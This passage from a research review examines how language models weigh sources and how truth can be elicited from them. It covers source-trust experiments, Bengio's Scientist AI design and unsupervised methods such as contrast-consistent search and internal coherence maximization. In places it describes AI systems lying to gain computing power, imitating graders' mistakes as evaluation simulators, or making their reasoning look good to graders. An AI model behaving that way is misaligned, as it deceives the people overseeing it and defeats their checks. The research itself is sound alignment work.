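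Models also misuse reliability figures given in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models saw a predictor's answer to a four-option question along with its stated accuracy. Both moved substantially toward that answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance and so gives no evidence, or 0%, which means the answer is wrong. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims from credible-looking sources sway models far more often than the user's own opinion does, especially when they are presented as the output of a lookup tool.

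Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that check claims against retrieved excerpts. Each excerpt had a label rating its source as high or low trust. The models had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, or was insufficient. They also had to give their confidence and say whether they wanted to search further. Su and colleagues then swapped the high and low labels without changing the excerpts or source names.

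Lowering trust reduced confidence and increased searching, as it should, in 49 of 50 comparisons. But it also changed the verdict in 4–23% of confident cases for Qwen3 models and up to 50% for Veri-R1, a model trained specifically for fact-checking. In one case, lowering the trust labels on two excerpts from a government website changed "supports" at 95% confidence to "not enough information" at 30–50%.

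Su and colleagues count any such change as an error, on the principle that the content should settle the verdict. But the two-source example suggests that the source should also count when the evidence is testimony the model can't check. The same assertion raises the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.39 if it comes from the low-trust source and to 0.77 if it comes from the more trusted one, so changing the source label can rightly change a yes-or-no verdict. Switching to "not enough information", as in most of the changes, is therefore defensible. Outright reversals, which were 13–40% of the changes in the main test, are not, because trusting a supporting source less should move the model back toward its prior, not make it confident that the claim is false.

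Further training made the problem worse in the larger Qwen3 model (8 billion weights), where the share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. Trust was not part of the reward, but every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, which could teach a model to treat the label as the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because reversals became rarer and the increase came from changes involving "not enough information". Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, while keeping the correct verdict the same, reduced the changes by 7–35% in four of six tests on the smaller model but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

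### One verified record

A stated trust label may be wrong, so a source's record of accuracy is a better basis for trust. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) reduces this problem to a simple game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. A model reads the game's history, in which a reporter announces the result of each press. The reporter is accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the button that gives the point may have changed, the reporter may have started reversing every result, or both, or neither.

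If the reports flip, either the buttons swapped or the reporter began to lie, and the reports alone can't show which. This is the corrupted reward channel problem in its simplest form. Nik Khah added one verified result, such as that round 5 really gave 0 points when the reporter had said 0. A reporter who starts lying does so in every later round, so this one result shows which change happened. The model had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

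| Model | Called an honest reporter a liar, nothing changed | Called an honest reporter a liar, buttons swapped | Called a liar honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 16% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 26% | 48% | 0.4% |

The models caught nearly every liar but often labeled honest reporters as liars too. Irrelevant details affected how often they made this error. For the larger Qwen model, checking round 6 instead of round 5 lowered accuracy on honest reporters by more than 30 points. For Llama, the error rate depended on which letter stood for "honest".

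Nik Khah had fixed rules in advance for discarding unreliable results, and the strictest reading of those rules excludes the 58% and both of Llama's figures for honest reporters. The 38% remains, because the same model answered perfectly on those histories when the prompt stated the answer. These are also older models, and they might do better if allowed to reason in writing.

This kind of bias is harmful when most sources are honest. If one reporter in ten lies and a model flags every liar but also 38% of the honest reporters, it will flag about 4.4 reporters in ten, only one of whom lies. A developer who discarded labels from flagged reporters would mostly discard good ones.

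The models' verdicts about who was lying also had little effect on their choices. When Nik Khah asked which of two new buttons paid, the correct choice after a liar's report was the other button. Even on histories where the Qwen models had correctly identified the liar in a separate prompt, they followed the liar's report more than 80% of the time.

### Imitating the best source

If a model had none of these faults and knew exactly how reliable each source was, a developer could ask it for the answer that the most reliable source would give. Earlier work that Joshi and colleagues cite found that asking a model to answer as a professor made it more truthful. Such an instruction is useful, but the model would still be imitating a source, even if a more reliable one.

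Suppose five independent sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and yes and no are correct equally often. A model that exactly reproduces one source's answers is right 80% of the time, while a model that uses all five as evidence and picks the majority answer is right 94% of the time. Training the model to reproduce one source's answers would penalize this improvement, because the model would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with that source.

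A developer can instead ask the model how a source better than any in the data would answer, such as a reviewer who never errs. The model has seen no text from that reviewer, so it could answer from its own understanding of the code or extend the opinions of the best reviewers it has read. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about flawless training labels implies that correct training answers may not distinguish these two behaviors. If even the best reviewers in the data approve code that fails on empty lists, a model that extends their opinions will say that a reviewer who never errs would call such code correct.

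## Can a model be trained to judge claims instead of predicting speakers?

When a developer asks a model how the best reviewer would answer, the model is still predicting a speaker, as it did throughout pretraining. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data so that "this source said X" and "X is true" always take different forms. A user could then ask about X itself. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system, called Scientist AI. A model trained on such data would no longer have to repeat its sources' mistakes to score well. Whether its answers about X would be true depends on an assumption about meaning that still needs testing.

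### Recording who said what

The rewriting step, contextualization, turns every piece of raw text into a record in one of two forms. A factual observation contains a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which is a record that a particular source said something, with the place and date. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, puts even the claims in scientific papers in this group. (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge.)

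Contextualization turns a false claim into a true statement about who made it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, whose claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, though he did write it. The paper also considers a web flooded with text asserting that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would assert this too, and every extra copy would make the problem harder to fix. After contextualization, each copy would only give the model more information about the people who make the claim.

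In the code example, each of the reviewer's 1,000 labels would become a record such as "the reviewer called snippet 417 correct". All of these records are true, including the 100 about snippets that fail on empty lists. Under ordinary training, a truthful model incurred a penalty of 469 bits for disagreeing with some of the labels. With contextualized data, a model can predict every verdict perfectly, and so incur no penalty, while still giving a high probability to a fault in those 100 snippets.

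### From a web page to an answer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate contextualization with a claim from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This step turns the web page into a record that the society made the claim in 2025, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

The main network, the predictor, takes statements in ordinary language and returns the probability that they are true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes's rule gives once it has taken all the records into account:

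$$P_n(y \mid x) \;=\; P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is its context, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, which might favor explanations with short descriptions. The training objective reaches zero only when the predictor's answer to every query equals the posterior. The posterior can be wrong if there are too few records or the prior is bad. The target is therefore the best-supported answer, which is also the standard for truth-tracking.

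To learn from the society's claim, the predictor has to explain why the society made it. Another network, the explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the record, such as that the society's members share a false belief. Whenever a source asserts something, the explainer must also include the claim itself. The predictor therefore has to give a probability $q$ that the Earth really is accelerating upward, even if no factual record settles the matter. The probability of the record is then

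$$q\,P(\text{society makes the claim} \mid \text{true}) \;+\; (1-q)\,P(\text{society makes the claim} \mid \text{false}).$$

Training adjusts $q$ and the two conditional probabilities to make the records more probable. The society would presumably make this claim whether or not it was true, so those two probabilities are about equal and the record hardly affects $q$, even if the page is copied a thousand times.

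Measurements do affect $q$, the probability that the flat-Earth claim is true. Measured gravitational acceleration is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, while a flat Earth accelerating upward as one piece would give the same reading everywhere. Suppose $q$ starts at 10%, and the observed difference has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is false and 0.001 if it is true. The odds in favor of the claim fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 8,100, so $q$ falls to about 0.01%.

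The network returns this 0.01% when a user asks in the factual form whether the Earth is accelerating upward, but a high probability when the user asks whether the society will repeat the claim next year. The predictor can answer at once or average over several sets of hidden statements from the explainer, which takes longer but should help with questions that need a chain of reasoning. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

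### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor will be accurate if it has enough data and computing power. Their argument depends on several premises that they support with informal reasoning rather than proofs.

The records must be true, not chosen to mislead the predictor, and informative enough in the long run to reveal the causes behind what people measure and say. The prior must also allow at least one correct explanation. Bengio and colleagues consider this reasonable because the explanations can be computer programs of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory.

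Facts also have to explain what people say better than other people's statements do. Bengio and colleagues expect them to, because one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can account for what many people wrote in different places. Without the fact, a model would have to explain each statement separately.

This doesn't guarantee that the predictor will find the right fact. Let $s$ be the probability that an empty-list snippet is faulty, and let $a$ and $b$ be the reviewer's chances of approving it if it is faulty and if it is good. The predicted chance of approval is

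$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b.$$

The reviewer approves every such snippet. If the predictor has learned that this reviewer always misses empty-list faults, then $a = b = 1$ and every value of $s$ fits the verdicts equally well, so the other evidence correctly determines $s$. But if the predictor knows only the reviewer's overall error rates, the best fit is $s = 0$, the same mistake that the gold loss correction made.

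The predictor needs evidence about empty lists that doesn't come from the reviewer's verdicts. Such evidence is easy to get for code, because running a program produces a factual observation. Bengio told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that there is no such ground truth for most topics people want predictions about. Data about history, society or what people want usually contain only what various people have said.

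For those topics, the argument depends on its most doubtful premise, that the factual form keeps its meaning for claims nobody has observed directly. The rule about the explainer gives the predictor practice with the factual form on every topic, but practice doesn't determine what the form means. "X is true" could mean that X is true, or that people who check things carefully would accept X. These two meanings agree on every measurement, program output and proof that the checkers got right.

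Bengio and colleagues reply that a factual statement has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with whatever it implies or contradicts, and with the measurements. A statement with some other hidden meaning would fit this evidence less well and take more bits to describe. This is a good argument against an arbitrary meaning but a weaker one against "careful people would accept X", because careful people's opinions also stay the same under translation and mostly avoid contradiction. That meaning would fit the evidence worse only where a record conflicts with what careful people accept.

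They propose testing the premise in any working system by comparing pairs of queries that differ only in form, checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and looking at subjects where the training data consist mostly of communication acts. When an audience member asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio named this one and conceded that a drift in meaning can't be ruled out completely. He suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model, which would catch a large drift but miss any misconception that both models share.

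The last premise is that training gets the predictor close to the posterior on the questions users ask. Bengio and colleagues use this to show that confident errors become rare. They count an answer as overconfident at level $\rho$ if the predictor gives a statement a probability above $1 - \rho/2$ when the posterior is below $1 - \rho$, or makes the corresponding error near zero. With $\rho = 10\%$, this means an answer above 95% when the records support less than 90%. Every such answer is more than five points from the posterior, so if answers that far off become rare, overconfident ones do too. The proof depends almost entirely on the premise, and the predictor could still be overconfident on unusual questions.

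The records don't settle most questions, so Bengio and colleagues also consider statements about the posterior itself. "The posterior probability of this harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false once the records and the prior are fixed. If the predictor's answer is within one point of the posterior, any answer between 91% and 94% shows the statement is true.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

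The other main part of the design, consequence-invariance, requires that training never reward an answer for its effects. The predictor is rewarded only for explaining a fixed set of past records. This excludes RLHF, because a rater's approval is an effect of the answer. It also excludes choosing between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could gain by lying now if the lie got it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

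The predictor may still forecast outcomes that its own answers will cause. For example, if voters trust the system, naming either candidate as the winner of an election might make that candidate win. Training therefore has the predictor estimate how probable each result would be if the system released a particular forecast, because that probability has a single value for each forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

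The formal version of the condition considers swaps of future events that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as reversing the results of future coin flips. Training has to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it can't favor the one that leads to a preferred future. The condition removes a reason to mislead people but doesn't make answers accurate, because a predictor that answers 50% to everything is unaffected by any such swap.

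Bengio and colleagues use the condition mainly to argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated false answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### What exists so far

Contextualization exists only as a set of requirements, and Bengio and colleagues state that they do not provide a completed algorithm. Writing one requires deciding what counts as an observation, which isn't always obvious. Their plan treats data from medical studies and replicated experiments as factual and claims in papers as communication acts, but most measurements reach the training data through papers.

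They also don't intend the predictor to start from an ordinary pretrained model, because their argument covers only a predictor trained entirely on contextualized data. An ordinary model has already learned from text in which facts and claims look the same. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning such a model would lose the mathematical guarantees but is still worth trying. The plan is to continue training a capable model on contextualized data and see whether it becomes less deceptive without losing ability. LawZero also plans to train small models, with under about 10 billion weights, from scratch.

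There seems to be no published experiment of either kind yet. The closest evidence is the source-tag experiments, which show that a network can learn to treat an arbitrary marker as a sign of reliability. They don't show that the network would interpret the marker correctly on subjects where it had seen only unreliable text.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that still conditions on a speaker, in this case an evaluator. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying reliability, with reliability as an input, and after training asks the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Like the reviewer who never errs, the ideal evaluator may never appear in training, so the model has to extrapolate.

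### Does the design escape the impossibility results?

Bengio claims that Scientist AI provides enough for safety, although it does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He treats the predictor as a classifier with three outputs, "true", "false" and "unknown". He argues that at worst it will answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, so "unknown" is uninformative, but a confident "true" or "false" can be trusted. A system that checks an AI agent's proposed actions could therefore block any action unless the predictor is confident that the risk of harm is low.

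Friedl and colleagues state in one sentence that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, citing a 2025 description of the proposal, but they don't work through the case. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both their paper and the 2026 paper on Scientist AI.) Their definition of honesty covers a system that states one best guess, whereas the predictor gives probabilities. The definition can easily be extended to the predictor because a probability also implies a best guess.

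The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes an evaluator whose systematic errors earn the model reward. In Scientist AI, the reviewer is no longer that evaluator, because the predictor can correctly predict what the reviewer will say and still disagree about whether it is true. The closest equivalent is the process that decides which statements count as facts. If that process accepts only sound measurements, program outputs and proofs, it makes few systematic errors, and the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow.

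A looser process for deciding which statements count as facts would bring the problem back. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested a rough first version in which language models, with some human oversight, would pick out statements that 99.9% of people would accept as facts. Bengio replied that this was the plan, and added that the mathematics would probably not apply to this version. Under this rule, a misconception that nearly everyone shares would be recorded as fact, and the predictor would do best by repeating it.

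The theorem about flawless labels is harder to avoid. It assumes a training method that favors neither an honest system nor an evaluation simulator. Bengio and colleagues try to get around this assumption by using an objective with a single best predictor, the posterior. But the prior has to specify how "X is true" relates to everything else people might measure or say. Nobody can write that down for a whole natural language, so in practice the network has to learn it from the data.

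Friedl and colleagues take the meaning of each question as given and show that the system may have learned the wrong goal, whereas Bengio and colleagues fix the goal through the training objective and have to argue that the network learns the right meaning. Their predictor can still be an evaluation simulator if it learns to treat "X is true" as meaning that careful people would accept X.

How much this matters depends on whether careful people's mistakes leave traces in the data. If the records include the results of running programs on empty lists, a predictor that uses the factual form for whatever reviewers would approve will predict those results badly and be penalized. This penalty pushes the model toward truth, which the reviewer's labels alone don't do. If a mistake leaves no trace in any measurement, program output or proof, only what people say can reveal it. In that case, training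 may again favor neither reading of the factual form, although a predictor that reads it correctly can still use people's disagreements as evidence.

Consequence-invariance doesn't change this. Both theorems hold even when the answer affects only the reward, so a model can be an evaluation simulator without trying to influence the world.

Bengio's claim about confident answers also depends on what the factual form has come to mean. The claim holds up well if the danger is that the predictor knows something and answers "unknown". But if the factual form has come to mean what careful people would accept, the predictor can be confident and wrong. In Christiano's example, the labelers would never notice that someone is going to blackmail Alice, so the predictor would be confident that nobody will, and a safety check that relied on it would let the harmful action through. Bengio and colleagues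 acknowledge that the predictor could also hold beliefs it can't put into words, but they argue that these would be dangerous only if they led to a coordinated pattern of errors, which their objective penalizes.

A small experiment could test whether a network learns to use factual observations for the truth or for the opinion of the most reliable source. It would need only a few changes to Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic setup, in which several agents state the results of made-up operations. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the data include computed results, written as factual observations, for some operations but not others. One agent is right 90% of the time and five others are right 70% of the time, all independently. On a question with no computed result, the five agree with each other and disagree with the best agent. The odds in favor of the five are $(0.7/0.3)^5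 \approx 69$ to 9, so their answer has about an 88% chance of being right. A network that uses the factual form for truth should give their answer roughly that probability, while one that uses it for the opinion of the most reliable source would favor the best agent's answer.

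## Can the truth be drawn out without any labels from the hard task?

Methods that use no labels from the hard task can often draw out the truth on standard tests, sometimes about as well as training on correct labels. In place of hard-task labels, they use coherence, meaning how well a set of answers fits together, or correct labels from an easier task. They all assume that pretraining has already taught the model the right answers to much of what its labeler gets wrong. They tend to fail when something else in the data is more noticeable to the model than truth. Bad labels may draw out the truth less well than no labels.

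Greenblatt (2021), in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, suggested an early version. One copy of a model would answer questions, a second would judge whether the answers were truthful, and training would push the first toward answers the second approved. Greenblatt expected little improvement and thought the model would probably just learn a style that it would judge truthful.

### Contrast-consistent search

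Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's internal activity, using neither labels nor the model's own answers. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
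2. Run the model on both texts and record its activity at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, choosing the probe with the lowest average penalty over all pairs.

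If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, the penalty for one pair is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 \;+\; \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do that by giving 50% every time, so the second term, for confidence, is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. A probe that gives 90% and 20% has a penalty of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while one that gives 50% and 50% has a penalty of 0.25.

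On ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth that had already been trained on most of the datasets. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall. This result fits the idea that a model can know an answer and still say something else.

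### Why any yes-or-no feature passes the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the penalty without tracking truth. For any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero penalty, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. The feature could be whether the code reviewer would approve a snippet, so an evaluation simulator can also have zero penalty.

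The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues ran the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, using movie reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When each prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

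In a subtler test, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion about the new text. It began with examples in which Alice classified texts by topic correctly, except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though the probes differed only in their random starting points. They did well on other topics. This resembles the problem of the reviewer who is reliable except on empty lists.

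Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs, because in the test with stated opinions a probe could instead check whether two words in the prompt match. They also found that a standard statistical method made similar predictions, even though it ignores consistency and picks the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most. Much of the original success may therefore come from the contrast pairs, with truth happening to be the most noticeable difference.

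Collin Burns argued that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so a developer could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would pass the consistency test.

### Internal coherence maximization

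Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that the base model finds easy to predict from one another. The model then trains on those labels. For a set $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) \;=\; \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; \text{all the other labeled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D).$$

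The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute it, the developer takes each label in turn, puts the other labeled examples in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives that label. $I(D)$ counts simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same math problem correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, labeling every example "true" can score well, because identical labels are very easy to predict.

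Checking every possible labeling would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this causes, choosing whichever consistent labels score best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by an amount $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

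Step 4 lets the search undo early mistakes. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 60% chance of being accepted at the start and less than 1% after 7,000 steps. The method usually needs two to four steps per label. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

This differs from asking the model each question separately. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a closely related measure with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is the most popular choice for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. The most probable pair is therefore mayonnaise on both, although mayonnaise is not the top choice for either food. Similarly, a model's answer to one question can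 change when its answers to other questions are taken into account.

The table gives accuracy in percent after training Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources. For contrast-consistent search, it gives the accuracy of the best probe.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution right? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (correct) |
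| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person per question) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Not tested | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (correct) |

The base models had been close to guessing on the first three tasks when asked directly. On the last task, five human annotators averaged about 60%, so coherence brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. Wen and colleagues say they first suspected the results were too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and reran everything. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

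In another test, the method's labels led to much better results than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the method's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining mistakes probably fit that understanding too, and the method is unlikely to remove errors of this kind.

The method can't find a standard the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance.

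They also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 without human preference labels. They labeled 5,000 pairs of responses by coherence, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained the assistant against it. A separate reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored this assistant as high on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code. However, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on coherence labels. It reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were near chance, so good human labels can still help.

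### Correct labels from an easier task

Training on easy questions avoids the sun-poem problem, because the labels show what the developer wants. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and other base models on school science, college science, trivia and grade-school math. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

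$$\frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three scores are accuracies on hard questions. If the untrained model scores 50%, training on hard questions raises that to 70%, and training on easy questions raises it to 66%, then easy training recovers 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. This measure is stricter than PGR because its baseline is the untrained strong model's accuracy rather than the weak labeler's.

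The largest Llama 2 model usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, often from only eight or ten easy examples in the prompt. On college science questions, it recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy labels gave higher accuracy on these questions than training on the hard ones.

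Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples lead the model to use a general representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty. But people agreed on the answers to all the hard test questions, so the experiment can't rule out that the model was imitating well-informed people, which is the problem in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about flawless labels. Hase and colleagues also caution that the results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, and that the models may have seen some test questions during pretraining.

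Kordi and colleagues later found that the benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty grows, which is also a reason for caution. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues say that training on easy data doesn't work well in practice if the hard data are different enough.

### Grading the reasoning on questions people can judge

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, a 2025 essay, applies the easy-to-hard idea to open-ended research. Graders don't need to know the answer to a question, because they reward an AI agent for how it reaches its answer, including how it changes its mind when it finds new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers choose topics on which graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, and avoid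 ones such as whether to ban guns. They train several agents under slightly different conditions. To answer an important question, the agents do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, then give a joint answer.

The essay proposes checking the result by withholding all data from after 2020, then testing whether the agents forecast better than people and rediscover the main findings of the following years. This is a good test of truth-tracking because the answers come from later events rather than a labeler's opinion, but it covers only questions that have since been settled.

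The proposal's main weakness is that an agent could learn to make its reasoning look good to graders. The essay concedes this and limits its claim to agents that sincerely try to do the work and keep doing so as the tasks get harder. It argues that such agents need only reach better conclusions than people would, so some inherited bias is acceptable. One critic commented that an agent could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers withheld so much knowledge that the agent became a poor researcher. Another pointed out that the worrying mistakes are subtle ones that look like good work.

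### Three difficulties that standard tests leave out

Canavan and colleagues tested whether these approaches still work when the data are less convenient. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights for most experiments and with 70 billion for some. They compared several kinds of method:

- contrast-consistent search and other probes that need no labels
- a probe trained on the easy task of comparing two numbers
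- bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous answers, a cheaper substitute for internal coherence maximization with similar accuracy

They also tried to improve on these in two ways. One combined the penalty from contrast-consistent search with training on the easy labels. The other, ensembling, combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some of them tracked truth. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy task.

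Methods may pick up a feature that is more noticeable than truth. In one dataset, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem. When Canavan and colleagues added a line attributing one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation points and question marks to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

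Naturally occurring features caused larger failures. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political statements from a fact-checking site were factually correct. All of them except some of the ensembles agreed more with labels for whether a statement was left-wing than with labels for whether it was correct. In another test, they had to judge whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit. All of them except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexually explicit content. The ensembles that were exceptions in the first test failed this one.

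**Unbalanced training sets.** A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. This is a problem for the third step of contrast-consistent search. If every claim in the training set is true, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. As expected, probes did much worse when every math solution in the training set was correct. Surprisingly, they did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong.

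A more realistic dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The score was the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on these sequences, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Results were poor even with a balanced training set. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the research, attribute this partly to noticeable features such as answer length.

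**Questions with no definite answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated how much of the spread in all the scores came from within the math solutions:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

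Here $G$ is the math scores, $P$ is the opinion scores, and $\mu$ is their averages. The result is close to 100% if the opinions all get about the same middling score, and 50% if the method scores both groups alike. Every method without labels from the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the math solutions well. Some probes had mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

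Mixing the two approaches and ensembling sometimes helped, but neither helped reliably on any of the three problems. The tests didn't include fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods or internal coherence maximization itself, and the models are small by current standards. The mixture of math and politics is artificial, but the political and news comments are ordinary data, and the prompt made clear which question to answer.

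### When the misconception is the coherent answer

A careful developer might notice and remove a feature such as a political leaning or a professor's opinion. A misconception that most people share is harder to remove, because nobody checking would recognize it as a misconception. It also meets the requirements of coherence, since its believers don't contradict themselves and it often follows a simple rule that makes each answer easy to predict from the others.

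Suppose a base model has read a lot of code review by people who approve code that fails on empty lists, and internal coherence maximization has to label 100 snippets with this fault. If the other 99 carry the label "correct", the model gives "correct" a probability of 95% for the last one, a surprisal of 0.074 bits. If the other 99 carry the true label "faulty", the model adapts and gives "faulty" 90%, a surprisal of 0.152 bits. Neither labeling contains a contradiction, so the method chooses the false one because its total surprisal is lower, at 7.4 bits against 15.2. If the base model leaned the other way, the method would choose the true labeling. The method therefore amplifies whichever view the base model already leans toward.

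Qiu and colleagues argue that a search for coherence is less likely to settle on a conspiracy theory than on the truth, because the pretrained model already contains an enormous amount of evidence and a falsehood that conflicts with it will score badly. They add that stronger reasoning should expose contradictions that are hard to find, and that wrong ideologies have usually been revealed by their conflict with new observations. They concede that they don't know whether this is enough to settle on a single answer.

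Their mathematics shows how much depends on pretraining. Let $b$ be the number of bits the model needs to encode all the true answers. If the developer has $N$ correctly labeled questions and balances accuracy on those against coherence, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the accuracy over all the questions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4b + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

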